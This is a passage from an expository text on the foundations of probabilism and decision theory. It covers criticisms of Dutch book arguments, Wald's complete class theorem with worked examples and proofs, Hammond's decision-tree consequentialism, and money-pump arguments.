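We can find the fault without looking at the world, so it lies within the person's beliefs, as deductive inconsistency does, rather than in how well the credences fit the facts. Christensen doesn't present this as a conclusive proof. He admits that one might suspect the link between credences and odds of presupposing the probability axioms, because expected utility theory contains the same link. He answers that someone who had never heard of the axioms could still find the link natural, in which case it gives the axioms some independent support.

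### Has value gone from the argument?

The 1996 argument has the same problem with additivity as its predecessors, because credences might sanction two bets separately without sanctioning them together. In 2004 Christensen restricted the first premise to simple agents, who value only money and value every extra dollar equally. For them, two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values. If a simple agent's credences are incoherent, they sanction bets that are certain to lose her money, the only thing she values, and Christensen infers that the credences are defective. Because he locates the fault in the credences themselves, he concludes that they are defective in anyone who holds them, whatever else that person cares about.

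Vineberg thinks this last step fails. A simple agent's beliefs sanction bets only in combination with her simple preferences, so the argument condemns the combination. The same beliefs might be harmless in someone with other preferences. Vineberg therefore thinks Christensen has hidden the practical side of the argument rather than removed it. She made a related charge in 1997, arguing that "sanctioning as fair" is vague and that each way of making it precise brings preferences back in.

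Christensen has a point. Making a simple agent's credences coherent removes the sure loss without changing her preferences, so it is natural to blame the credences. But this shows only that the credences make the difference in her case. Incoherent credences could do so in combination with her preferences without being a defect in every other combination. Extending the conclusion from simple agents to everyone seems to require assuming that credences have the same normative link to value in all of us, which Christensen finds intuitive, though Vineberg sees little support for it.

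She also revives the Czech book. A simple agent surrounded by bookmakers who always put her on the winning side would get more of the only thing she wants by being incoherent. Christensen can fairly answer that he is concerned with a logical defect rather than with whether incoherence is profitable, but then he can't rely on losing money being bad to show that the defect exists.

Vineberg doesn't reject the inconsistency reading altogether. Suppose that a person's credences guide her valuations, that she values a bet by its expected value, and that the payoffs are in utility. If her credences are incoherent, there is a set of bets that she should consider individually fair but that together guarantee her a loss. Her way of valuing things is therefore self-defeating, whatever goods she wants. This follows from her credences and her rule of valuation, so it holds even if she refuses to bet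 or never meets a bookmaker. Because the result depends on these assumptions, someone who concludes that incoherent credences are irrational as such must still show that reason requires credences to guide valuations in this way, and Brian Hedden has argued that the expected-value rule already presupposes part of probabilism.

### Later proposals and verdicts

Mahtani (2014), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, brings the argument closer to logic by changing what counts as a sure loss. On a standard definition, a set of sentences is inconsistent if no interpretation makes them all true. Similarly, Mahtani's test for incoherence is whether the bets that a person regards as fair include some combination that loses money however we interpret the claims in them.

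Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, so a bet that they are different cannot possibly win, yet an ancient astronomer could reasonably have taken it at some price. Under Mahtani's test he is not incoherent, because the bet would win if "Hesperus" named Mars. The book against the weather prices passes the test, because the person loses whatever two claims replace rain and snow. The loss is 0.10, or 1.10 if both claims are true. Mahtani concludes that the Dutch book arguments for the probability axioms succeed on this understanding. Her account of the inconsistency is better, but it still concerns bets that a person would accept as fair, and it leaves open whether credences commit people to judging bets fair.

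Other writers have been harsher. Secchi (2014), in *The main two arguments for probabilism are flawed*, contends that the Dutch book argument cannot work without an ad hoc premise. *Dutch Book Argument in favor of Probabilism?* accepts none of the versions by Armendt, Howson and Christensen. It argues that Armendt's and Christensen's leave the old problems unsolved and that Howson's gives no support to probabilism. Even the sympathetic blog post *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* admits that its author knows of no satisfactory statement of the argument, before attempting one.

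In a 2019 post, Pettigrew argues that "by their fruits" reasoning, his term for judging a state of mind by the choices it leads to, fails in both the Dutch book argument and money-pump arguments. In a money pump, a person with circular preferences repeatedly pays for trades that bring her back to where she started. His short book *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) sets out betting arguments for probabilism and several other norms and considers the main objections to them.

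There is also some doubt about whether a mind has to be undivided. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a disunified mind*, discusses Dutch books and similar arguments as ways of exploiting a decision maker who knows as much as the bookmaker does. In the weather case, she could protect herself without changing any of her credences, by noticing that the three trades together lose 0.10. She is exploited only if she considers them separately. *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* highlights the assumption that all of a person's beliefs must be consistent with one another, and traces it to Ramsey's description of belief as a map to steer by. Setting two prices for one prospect is clearly a fault in a person who steers by a single map. But if people keep several partial maps and consult whichever suits the occasion, the two prices may be a normal result of how they store their beliefs, and it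 would take a further argument to show that they ought to merge the maps.

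## Coherence from undominated decisions: the complete class theorem

The Dutch book argument relies on bets that most people are never offered. In the LessWrong post *Complete Class*, Abram Demski (2018) considers this a serious flaw. He wants a consequentialist foundation for decision theory, one that shows directly why good reasoning matters for the decisions people actually face. Someone choosing a medical treatment is not playing a hypothetical game for money, and Demski sees no purely consequentialist reason for her to choose in a way that would do well in such a game.

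He agrees with the philosophers who say that a Dutch book illustrates an inconsistency in a person's beliefs. He also thinks that bets are a useful tool and may even convince someone to put numbers on her beliefs. But he objects that the argument in effect defines belief as willingness to bet, whereas a consequentialist theory should connect beliefs to actions of every kind. Money pumps have a similar defect. A person who prefers strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to strawberry may really keep changing her mind and end up with no ice cream. But the money-pump story assumes that she won't notice this happening, and it leaves what she loses through indecision out of what she weighs when she decides.

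Demski prefers to start from dominance. One option dominates another when it is at least as good in every possible state and better in at least one. If a person is about to choose a dominated option, a friend can point out the better one, and the person can switch without risk of doing worse. Demski likes that the friend helps the irrational person, whereas the bookmaker in a Dutch book argument exploits her.

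A Dutch book is a special case of dominance. Taking all three trades at the weather prices costs the person 0.10 in every state, and declining them costs nothing, so declining dominates. But she has that choice only if somebody offers her the trades. The complete class theorem applies to whatever options a person really has. Roughly, if none of them dominates her choice, then her choice is optimal for some probability distribution over the states.

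### Wald's theorem

The theorem comes from statistics. Abraham Wald treated a statistical method as a rule for making decisions from data, and he compared rules by how badly they do in each possible state of the world. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) considered the class of rules that are optimal for some prior, a probability distribution over the possible states before the evidence comes in. He proved that, under weak conditions, for every rule outside this class there is a rule inside it that does at least as well in every state. So even a statistician who thinks priors are meaningless can choose only from this class without doing worse in any state.

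A class of rules is complete if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) developed the general theory, and Wald and Wolfowitz's *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (1951) covered the case with finitely many distributions and decisions. Demski also considers only finite problems. With infinitely many states, an admissible rule may match only an "improper" prior, whose weights add up to infinity. Demski grants that the justification for using probabilities is weaker in that case.

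### States, losses and rules

Demski illustrates the theorem with two states and four actions. Every other action dominates the fourth, so we can leave it out and attach a story to the numbers he gives for the remaining three. A street trader has to decide what to put on her stall before she knows whether the day will be dry or wet, and her payoffs are:

| Stock | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 1 | 10 |
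| Newspapers | 2 | 2 |
| Sunglasses | 10 | 1 |

The states θ are dry and wet, and the actions a are the three kinds of stock. Statisticians usually work with a loss L(θ, a), which is lower when the result is better. Here the loss is the negative of the payoff.

The trader may also make an observation x before she chooses, such as hearing a forecast on the radio. A likelihood function F(x | θ) gives the probability of each observation in each state. A decision rule δ says which action to take after each observation, and its risk in a state is its average loss there:

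$$R(\theta,\delta)=\sum_x F(x\mid\theta)\,L(\theta,\delta(x)).$$

Suppose the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time in either kind of weather. If the trader brings umbrellas when she hears "wet" and sunglasses when she hears "dry", her average payoff on dry days is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1, or 8.2. It is the same on wet days, so the rule has a risk of −8.2 in both states.

A rule may also be a mixed strategy, which chooses among other rules at random, for instance by tossing a coin. Its risk in a state is the average of those rules' risks in that state. A rule is admissible if no available rule dominates it when their risks are compared state by state.

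None of this requires a probability for dry weather. If we add a prior π, we can average the risk over the states as well:

$$r(\pi,\delta)=\sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\,R(\theta,\delta).$$

A rule is Bayes-optimal for π if no available rule has a lower value of r(π, δ).

### What is wrong with newspapers

Now suppose the radio is broken, so the trader has only her three actions and mixtures of them. Neither umbrellas nor sunglasses dominates newspapers, because umbrellas are worse on a dry day and sunglasses are worse on a wet one. She might well consider newspapers the cautious choice.

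But she could toss a fair coin and bring umbrellas on heads and sunglasses on tails. Her expected payoff is then (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5 whether the day is dry or wet, so the coin toss's (5.5, 5.5) dominates the newspapers' (2, 2). Any other mixture that gives umbrellas a probability between 1/9 and 8/9 also dominates newspapers.

No prior favours newspapers. If the probability of a dry day is π, the expected payoff is 10 − 9π for umbrellas and 1 + 9π for sunglasses. These add up to 11, so at least one is 5.5 or more, while the payoff for newspapers is never more than 2. By the theorem, whenever no prior favours a choice, as with newspapers, some available rule dominates it.

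### The proof

Suppose there are k states and finitely many actions and observations. Each rule δ then has k risks, one for each state, which we can treat as a point in k-dimensional space. Let S be the set of these points for all rules.

S is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If one rule has risks s and another has risks t, a person can follow the first with probability q and the second otherwise. This mixed strategy has risks qs + (1 − q)t, a point on the segment between s and t.

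Now let δ be an admissible rule with the risks r = (r₁, …, r_k), and let Q be the set of all points that are lower than r in every coordinate. No point of Q can belong to S, since a rule with those risks would dominate δ. Q is also convex. A separating plane therefore exists, as in de Finetti's geometry of prices, and it gives us weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$, not all zero, such that

$$\sum_j w_j x_j\;\le\;\sum_j w_j s_j\qquad\text{for every }x\text{ in }Q\text{ and every }s\text{ in }S.$$

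None of the weights can be negative. Q contains points whose first coordinate is as far below zero as we like, so if $w_1$ were negative, we could make the left side larger than any number. But the right side is fixed for a given s, so the inequality would fail.

Since the weights are nonnegative and not all zero, we can divide them by their sum to get a probability distribution π. Points of Q come as close to r as we like, so the inequality also holds at r itself:

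$$\sum_j \pi_j r_j\;\le\;\sum_j \pi_j s_j\qquad\text{for every }s\text{ in }S.$$

The left side is the Bayes risk of δ under π, and the right side is the Bayes risk of any other rule. So δ is Bayes-optimal for π.

For the trader's coin toss, the plane is the line through umbrellas (1, 10) and sunglasses (10, 1). Along this line, she gains one unit on wet days for each unit she gives up on dry days, so the two states must have equal weight and the toss is optimal only for a prior of 1/2. Bringing umbrellas every day is also admissible, and it is optimal for any prior that makes a wet day at least as likely as a dry one.

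### Priors that rule out a state

Demski's post says that a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior, but the "if" half is slightly too strong. Suppose two actions have payoffs (5, 1) and (5, 3) across two states, and the prior gives the first state probability 1. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 5, because the prior gives no weight to the only state in which they differ. So (5, 1) is Bayes-optimal even though (5, 3) dominates it.

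The converse does hold for priors with full support, which give every state positive probability. If another rule dominated δ, its risk would be no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Since that state has positive probability, the other rule would also have a lower Bayes risk, so δ wouldn't be optimal. Rougier (2015) sets this proof as homework in *HW4, Theory of Inference 2015/6*.

There are several ways to deal with priors that rule out a state. The economist Charles Manski recommends discarding dominated options before applying any other criterion. Statisticians have also used several priors in sequence. Brown's *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems with Finite Sample Spaces* (1981) builds a complete class in steps, each of which finds the Bayes-optimal rules for a modified version of the problem. In the example, a prior that puts all its probability on the first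 state leaves a tie, and a further prior on the second state breaks it in favour of (5, 3). Li and Meeden's *A Minimal Complete Class Theorem for Decision Problems* (1994) applies stepwise methods to problems with finitely many states.

Some admissible rules are not optimal for any prior with full support, so we can't avoid the trouble by assuming full support. Demski originally claimed that every admissible rule is optimal for some such prior, until Jessica Taylor gave a counterexample in a comment on his post. Suppose someone has to forecast the probability p that a coin will land heads. Her loss is (1 − p)² if it lands heads and p² if it lands tails. The forecast p = 0 is admissible, because it has no loss if the coin lands tails, and every other forecast has some. But if the prior probability of heads is π, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is p = π. So p = 0 is optimal only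 if π = 0, and that prior does not have full support.

The reason is that a small move away from zero lowers the loss on heads far more than it raises the loss on tails. Moving the forecast from 0 to 0.01, for example, lowers the loss on heads by 0.0199 and raises the loss on tails by only 0.0001. The ratio of these two changes grows as the move shrinks, so if heads has any positive probability, a small enough move lowers the expected loss.

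This can't happen if there are only finitely many forecasts to choose from. If forecasts must be multiples of 0.1, for example, p = 0 is optimal whenever the probability of heads is 0.05 or less. Demski suspected that his original claim was still true for finite sets of actions but did not know how to show it, and it is in fact true. Take an admissible rule with risks r, and look among the achievable risks s that are no higher than r in any state for the largest total improvement, $\sum_j (r_j-s_j)$. Because the rule is admissible, the answer is zero. This is a linear program, so duality provides a number $\lambda_j\ge 0$ for each state such that

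$$\sum_j (1+\lambda_j)(r_j-s_j)\;\le\;0\qquad\text{for every }s\text{ in }S.$$

The weights 1 + λ_j are all positive. Dividing them by their sum gives a full-support prior for which the rule is optimal. So in finite problems the admissible rules are exactly those that are Bayes-optimal for some full-support prior.

### Did the probabilities come in with the coin?

An argument for having probabilities shouldn't assume that people already have them. The likelihood function F seems to assume this, but Demski easily removes the assumption by including observation errors in the state. For example, if a thermometer might read one degree when the temperature is zero, we can list two states with a temperature of zero, one where the thermometer reads one and another where it reads zero. Every observation then has a likelihood of 0 or 1 in each state.

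Mixed strategies are a harder problem, and Demski admits that they are much more central to the argument. Without them, S might not be convex, and newspapers would be undominated. He replies by making the coin part of the state of the world as well. The trader then faces four states: dry-heads, dry-tails, wet-heads and wet-tails. The trader can mix umbrellas and sunglasses by looking at the coin and bringing umbrellas if it shows heads and sunglasses if it shows tails. We can describe this plan without probabilities.

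To compare plans whose results depend on the coin, Demski assumes that the trader ranks them within each kind of weather, and he uses a theorem by Marcus Pivato on separable preferences to turn the ranking into numerical utilities. He says that the independence axiom, a standard condition on preferences among gambles, then follows from admissibility. He offers this only as a sketch of a longer proof. An earlier step uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives utilities from preferences among lotteries, and Taylor objected that such preferences already involve probabilities. Demski answered that the step was temporary and that the coins later replace the probabilities.

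The reply removes probabilities from the description of a mixed strategy, but it also complicates the dominance argument. With four states, the coin plan no longer dominates newspapers, because in the dry-heads state the trader sells umbrellas for 1 when newspapers would have paid 2. The case against newspapers now depends on her own ranking of the plans. Whether the day is dry or wet, she would rather have 1 or 10, depending on the coin, than 2 for certain. Most people would rank the plans that way, but a very cautious trader might not, and dominance alone is no reason for her to change her mind.

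She doesn't need the coin if she can fill half the stall with umbrellas and half with sunglasses. If half a stall earns half as much, she makes 5.5 whatever the weather, so splitting the stall dominates newspapers in actual earnings, not just expected earnings. The argument is therefore strongest when people can divide their options, as investors often can, and weaker when they must take one option whole.

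### Where the losses come from

The theorem also takes the losses as given, and whether a choice is admissible can depend on the size of the gaps between them, not only on their order. Suppose newspapers paid 7 in either weather instead of 2. The trader's ranking of the three kinds of stock in each kind of weather would not change, and newspapers would still be in the middle. But 7 is more than the coin toss's expected payoff of 5.5, so the coin toss would no longer dominate newspapers, and they would be optimal for any probability of a dry day between 1/3 and 2/3.

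This isn't a problem if payoffs are sums of money and the trader cares only about her average takings. In other cases, somebody has to explain what the numbers measure, usually in terms of a person's preferences among gambles. Furtado (2022), in *The Behavioral Implications of Statistical Decision Theory*, notes that Wald's theory had always lacked formal foundations of this kind. He supplies axioms on preferences over decision rules and experiments for a broad class of such models, and shows that some natural-looking rules violate them. Axioms like these can justify the losses, but Demski wanted an argument that did not start by assuming that a person's preferences are consistent.

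### Manski's objection

Demski says his position is close to Manski's in *Actualist rationality* (2011), except that they disagree about the complete class theorem. He reports that Manski dismisses the theorem as one more bad argument, but Demski thinks it answers Manski's concerns almost exactly.

Those concerns are about the usual arguments for maximizing expected utility, which begin with axioms about how a person would choose from many different menus. In the working paper *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008), Manski imagines a farmer choosing what to plant from one menu of crops. The farmer has no reason to care whether his choice would be consistent with choices from menus he will never see, so Manski concludes that advice to him should refer only to the options and payoffs he has. If the farmer has no probabilities, Manski thinks the only advice compelling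 enough that everyone should accept it is to avoid dominated options. If he has probabilities, Manski adds that he should also reject an option when another gives him at least as good a chance of exceeding every payoff level and a better chance for some level. Beyond that, Manski says expected utility has "no special status", and the farmer may maximize it, choose the option with the best worst case, or use some other criterion.

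Demski can reply that the theorem needs no imaginary menus. It starts from Manski's own advice, applied to the options the farmer has, and ends with choices that maximize expected utility for some prior. But Manski's advice compares the payoffs of actions in each state, while the theorem compares average payoffs, including those of mixed strategies. One of Manski's examples shows how much this difference matters.

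A farmer has three fields, and the coming season will be good for either corn or soy. A field of corn earns 2 in a corn season and loses 1 in a soy season, a field of soy does the reverse, and a fallow field earns nothing. He can plant corn or soy in the north field, soy or nothing in the east field, and corn or nothing in the west field. If he plants corn in the north, soy in the east and nothing in the west, he earns 1 in either season. These choices are circular, since he chooses corn over soy, soy over nothing, and nothing over corn. Manski argues that they are still rational, because no other available plan dominates this one or has a better worst case.

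But the farmer could toss a coin to decide between corn and soy in the north field, and plant soy in the east and corn in the west. His expected profit is then 1.5 in either season, so the circular plan is inadmissible by the theorem's standards, and no prior recommends it. Manski could fairly answer that the coin will leave the farmer with a profit of either 3 or 0, and that he has no obligation to gamble when he could have 1 for certain. This answer fails if the farmer can plant half of the north field with each crop, because he then earns 1.5 for certain and Manski's own advice rules out the circular plan.

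So Demski's answer to Manski works when people can spread their choices or already value gambles at their average payoff. Otherwise, Manski can accept the theorem without accepting that his farmer is irrational.

### A prior found afterwards

The theorem proves that a suitable prior exists, but not that anyone used one. Taylor raised this objection in a discussion of groups. If we treat each state as a person and the risk in that state as that person's loss, the same proof shows that a group choice minimizes a weighted sum of the members' losses whenever no other choice would help one member without harming another. This result resembles a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi used to support utilitarianism, though the proof doesn't require the weights to be equal.

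Taylor pointed out that a group might reach such an outcome by bargaining, and that we could work out the weights only after seeing what it had agreed on. In that case, the weighted sum rationalizes an outcome that bargaining produced. She added that the same criticism applies to the argument for priors. Demski replied that he basically agreed and would like to know what the alternative to Bayesian decision theory would be.

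Suppose the trader never thinks about how likely rain is, and follows Wald's minmax rule by always picking the strategy with the best worst-case average. With umbrellas, newspapers and sunglasses on offer, she tosses a fair coin between umbrellas and sunglasses, as if she thought a dry day had a probability of 1/2. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, shows more generally that someone who follows Wald's approach, including his minmax rule, may have preferences that conflict with expected utility and yet always choose as if she were maximizing it under some prior.

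At a second stall, raincoats pay 1 on a dry day and 10 on a wet one, while ice cream pays 4 on a dry day and 1 on a wet one. She maximizes her worst-case average by bringing raincoats with probability 1/4 and ice cream with probability 3/4, which earns an average of 3.25 in either weather. This mix maximizes her expected payoff only if the probability of a dry day is 3/4. She has learned nothing new about the weather, but the prior that rationalizes her choice has moved from 1/2 to 3/4 because it depends on the payoffs available to her.

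If she runs both stalls on the same day, however, her method earns an average of 5.5 + 3.25 = 8.75 in either weather. She could earn 11 for certain by bringing sunglasses to one stall and raincoats to the other, which would bring in 10 + 1 on a dry day and 1 + 10 on a wet one. When the stalls are treated as one decision, she must act on a single prior or some other plan will dominate hers. This is the best reply to the rationalization objection, because one prior has to fit all the decisions a person makes together and can't be invented separately for each. The argument is very close to the Dutch book, but it involves real stalls and needs no bookmaker.

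A similar idea gives some reason to look for a prior after the fact. Gilboa and Samuelson observe in *What were you thinking?* that an investor may ask a fund manager what beliefs lay behind her valuations. If no beliefs could justify all her valuations together, something has gone wrong, whatever she was actually thinking. Their test is more permissive than Demski's because it allows a set of probabilities instead of a single prior.

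The reply depends on the trader planning her choices together. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, study investors who dislike unknown probabilities. Earlier work showed that such an investor may refuse to trade an asset over a wide range of prices, which nobody who maximizes expected utility would do. That result assumes she knows the price when she decides. If she must instead place a limit order, which commits her in advance to trade only at certain prices, she behaves indistinguishably from someone who maximizes expected utility. The theorem applies to complete rules that a person adopts before the evidence comes in, and someone who decides afresh after each piece of evidence may depart from them.

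Even if a single prior fits everything a person does, her credences may differ from it. Someone with the incoherent credences about rain and snow might choose her stock by copying a sensible neighbour, and her choices could all be admissible. To conclude that her credences are irrational, Demski needs the further premise that credences ought to guide decisions. This is more plausible than the premise that they ought to set betting prices, because guiding decisions is a large part of what beliefs are for. But the requirement that choices be admissible doesn't imply it. A trader who is nearly certain of rain and brings sunglasses has made an admissible choice, because sunglasses are optimal under a prior she doesn't hold.

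## Coherence from consequentialist choice in decision trees

The complete class theorem takes a person's losses as given and applies to plans she adopts in advance. The economist Peter Hammond wanted to derive her values and probabilities from how she ought to act as a decision unfolds. His *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988) represents decision problems as trees and requires her choices to depend only on the consequences she can bring about, whatever the shape of the tree. From this he derives an ordering of her options and the independence axiom, the most disputed part of expected utility theory. With further assumptions, her choices also fit a probability distribution over uncertain states.

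### Trees and norms

A decision tree shows the possible courses of a decision problem, each ending in a consequence. At a decision node, the person chooses a branch. At a chance node, a process with known probabilities, such as a die roll, determines the branch. At an event node, the branch depends on an uncertain fact with no given probability, such as tomorrow's weather.

A behaviour norm is a rule that names the acceptable branches at every decision node of every tree. It may name several, but it must name at least one. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, explains the theory using only decision nodes and chance nodes, and he places three conditions on the norm:

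- Unrestricted domain: the norm covers every logically possible finite tree whose endings come from a given set of consequences.
- Consistency: at each decision node, the norm recommends the same branches whether we look at the whole tree or only at the subtree that starts there.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same lotteries over consequences available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both.

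If F(T) is the set of lotteries a person can reach in tree T, and Φ(T) is the set she can reach by acceptable choices, then consequentialism requires that Φ(T) = Φ(T′) whenever F(T) = F(T′). This is stronger than the familiar idea that we should judge acts by their results, because it also makes the shape of the tree irrelevant. Many economists instead use "consequentialism" for the rule that a person at a node should ignore how she got there, which is closer to Hammond's consistency.

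Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, borrows an illustration from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to order it with a radio, for $2,228.41 in total, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realizes that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. He can end up with the same things at the same prices whether he orders them together or one after the other, so by Hammond's condition he should choose the same way in both cases.

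### How the ordering arises

Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A when she has only two options at a time. When she has all three, at least one must be acceptable under the norm, say A. We can turn this menu into a tree where one branch gives her B immediately and the other leads to a second node where she chooses between A and C. She takes C there, so she never ends up with A. But the tree offers the same three consequences as the menu, so consequentialism requires A to be an acceptable result. If B were the acceptable option from the full menu, we could put B at the second node with A, and if it were C, we could put C there with B. Circular choices therefore always break one of the three conditions.

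The same kind of tree gives a full proof. Let p R q mean that the norm accepts p when only p and q are available. The norm must accept something from every pair, so either p R q or q R p, and R is therefore complete. Suppose p is acceptable from a larger menu, and a tree puts p and another option q together at a second node. An acceptable path leads to p, so p must be acceptable at that node, which means that p R q. If q R p as well, then q is also acceptable at the node, and therefore from the whole menu.

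Transitivity follows. Suppose p R q and q R r. The norm accepts something from the menu {p, q, r}. If it accepts r, it must also accept q, and if it accepts q, it must also accept p. It therefore accepts p in every case, which implies that p R r.

### Independence and continuity

The independence axiom concerns lotteries that share a part. Let αp + (1 − α)r be the lottery that gives p with probability α and r otherwise. The axiom states that, for any α above 0 and up to 1,

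$$p\;R\;q\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha p+(1-\alpha)r\;\;R\;\;\alpha q+(1-\alpha)r .$$

To derive the independence axiom, take a tree that begins with a chance node. With probability α the person reaches a choice between p and q, and otherwise she gets r. If she reaches the choice, consistency requires her to decide as she would if she had only ever faced p and q. The whole tree offers two lotteries. One gives p with probability α and r otherwise, and the other gives q with probability α and r otherwise. Consequentialism requires her to choose between them in the same way when she faces them outright, so r doesn't affect which one she chooses.

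The probability α cannot be zero. If it were, both mixtures would equal r, and the formula would imply that she is indifferent between any two options. Hammond avoids this by pruning every branch with zero probability.

The three conditions don't yet imply that an agent maximizes expected utility. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for a second bar. She can satisfy all three conditions by first minimizing the probability of death and considering candy only to break ties. But no utility function fits her choices, because if a second bar adds any utility, a small enough risk of death is worth taking to get it.

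Hammond excludes her with a continuity condition. If an option stays acceptable as the probabilities in a tree approach some positive values, it must still be acceptable at those values. Given a choice between one bar with a 10 per cent risk of death and two bars with a slightly higher risk, she takes one bar however small the difference, but takes two when the risks are equal, which violates the condition. With continuity added, the agent always maximizes $\sum_y p(y)\,v(y)$ for some utility function v, which is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Hammond considers this a minor addition. It does rule out a kind of extreme caution, but few people are so cautious that they won't cross a road to buy sweets.

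### A plan she will not carry out

Many people violate independence, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s. In Gustafsson's version, a person prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because both are risky and the first has the better prize. If getting nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $3 million has utility v, the first preference requires v/2 < 1, so v < 2, but the second requires v/3 > 2/3, so v > 2.

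Now she faces a decision tree. She rolls a die and gets nothing if it lands on 5 or 6. Otherwise she chooses between $1 million and a coin toss that pays $3 million on heads. The columns below show three equally likely cases.

| What she does | Die 1–4, heads | Die 1–4, tails | Die 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Tosses the coin | $3,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
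| Pays $1,000 beforehand to commit to the toss | $2,999,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

Before the roll, she prefers the plan of tossing the coin, since it gives her a one-in-three chance of $3 million. But if the die lands on 1, 2, 3 or 4, she faces a choice between a certain $1 million and an even chance of $3 million, and she takes the certain $1 million. She abandons her plan even though she had foreseen everything that happened.

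Her planning is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that her later plans are not simply what remains of her original one. Hammond finds the fault in her behaviour rather than in this inconsistency. He regards plans as irrelevant because only the first step of any plan takes effect before she can revise it. The tree leads her to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, but she would choose the one-in-three chance of $3 million if offered the two lotteries outright.

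Predicting her later choice doesn't prevent the loss. If she predicts that she will take the million, she knows that going ahead amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Suppose she prefers the coin plan even after a $1,000 fee. She will then pay the fee to commit herself, and in every column she has $1,000 less than if she had tossed the coin when the time came.

### Uncertain states and probability

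The same reasoning gives the sure-thing principle if an event node replaces the die. If two options have the same result unless an event E happens, a person must rank the options the same way she ranks the results they give if E happens.

This rules out a common pattern of preferences in Daniel Ellsberg's urn example. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", preferring the known odds in both cases. Suppose a person first learns whether the ball is yellow, and chooses between red and black only if it is not. Within each pair, both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so that payoff can make no difference by the time she chooses. She must therefore favour the same colour in both pairs.

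To get from here to probabilities, Hammond needs several more assumptions. Besides continuity, he assumes that in each state she ranks at least three consequences strictly, and that she ranks lotteries over consequences in the same way in every state. There must also be lotteries with known chances. Without the assumption that her ranking is the same in every state, her choices fit a number v(s, y) for each consequence y in each state s, which combines how likely the state is with how good the consequence would be in it. With that assumption, the numbers take the form

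$$v(s,y)=a_s+\rho_s\,u(y),\qquad P(s)=\frac{\rho_s}{\sum_t \rho_t},$$

where u is a single utility function and every $\rho_s$ is positive. Suppose that winning $100 adds 2 to her total if the day is dry and 1 if it is wet. The formula gives a probability of 2/3 for a dry day and 1/3 for a wet one.

She might instead think both kinds of day equally likely and enjoy money twice as much in good weather. She would still rank lotteries the same way in each state, and she would make all the same choices. The probability is unique only if we also assume that a consequence has the same utility in every state. So the theorem shows that her choices fit a probability distribution, but identifying that distribution with her credences requires a further assumption about her values.

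Savage's 1954 theorem faces the same difficulty. He described an act as a function from states to consequences and placed postulates directly on preferences among acts. Mongin (2018), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and Stochastic Independence*, notes that these postulates entail expected utility with a unique subjective probability. Savage did not need dice with known chances, but he needed infinitely many states, whereas Hammond uses finitely many. Savage also allowed zero-probability events. The main difference is that Savage assumed an ordering and the sure-thing principle at the outset, while Hammond derives both from behaviour in trees.

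### Money pumps

Money pumps do for preferences what Dutch books do for credences. A money-pump argument is meant to show that someone whose preferences break a certain rule would, in some possible situation, pay for something she could have kept for free.

Gustafsson's example is an academic in 1955 with an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays so much more. A corrupt dean can take her through this cycle of positions, charging her $20 for each trade. If she knows all his offers in advance, however, she will accept the assistant professorship and then refuse further trades.

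The dean can exploit her despite her foresight by changing the order of his offers. He first asks for $20 to leave her with the full professorship and make no further offers. If she refuses, he offers the associate professorship, and if she refuses that, the assistant one. She knows that she would accept the last offer, so at the second she would be choosing between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. At the start she is therefore choosing between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20. She prefers the full professorship minus $20, so she pays, although she could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing all three offers.

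Gustafsson constructs money pumps of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity he finds only something close to a money pump, in which a person pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of something better. His arguments rely on what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice at a node depends only on what the person can still reach from there. This principle is very close to Hammond's consistency condition.

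### Is it irrational to have no preference?

A person violates completeness if she has a preferential gap, meaning that she neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent between them, she would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But she may still have no preference after the dollar is added.

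There is a simple pump for such gaps. She swaps the egg for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against her preferences. But nothing compels her to make the second swap, so an exploiter can't count on a profit. Gustafsson therefore designs a pump that leaves her no choice. Applied to the egg, it consists of four offers, each of which she gets only if she has refused the ones before:

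1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

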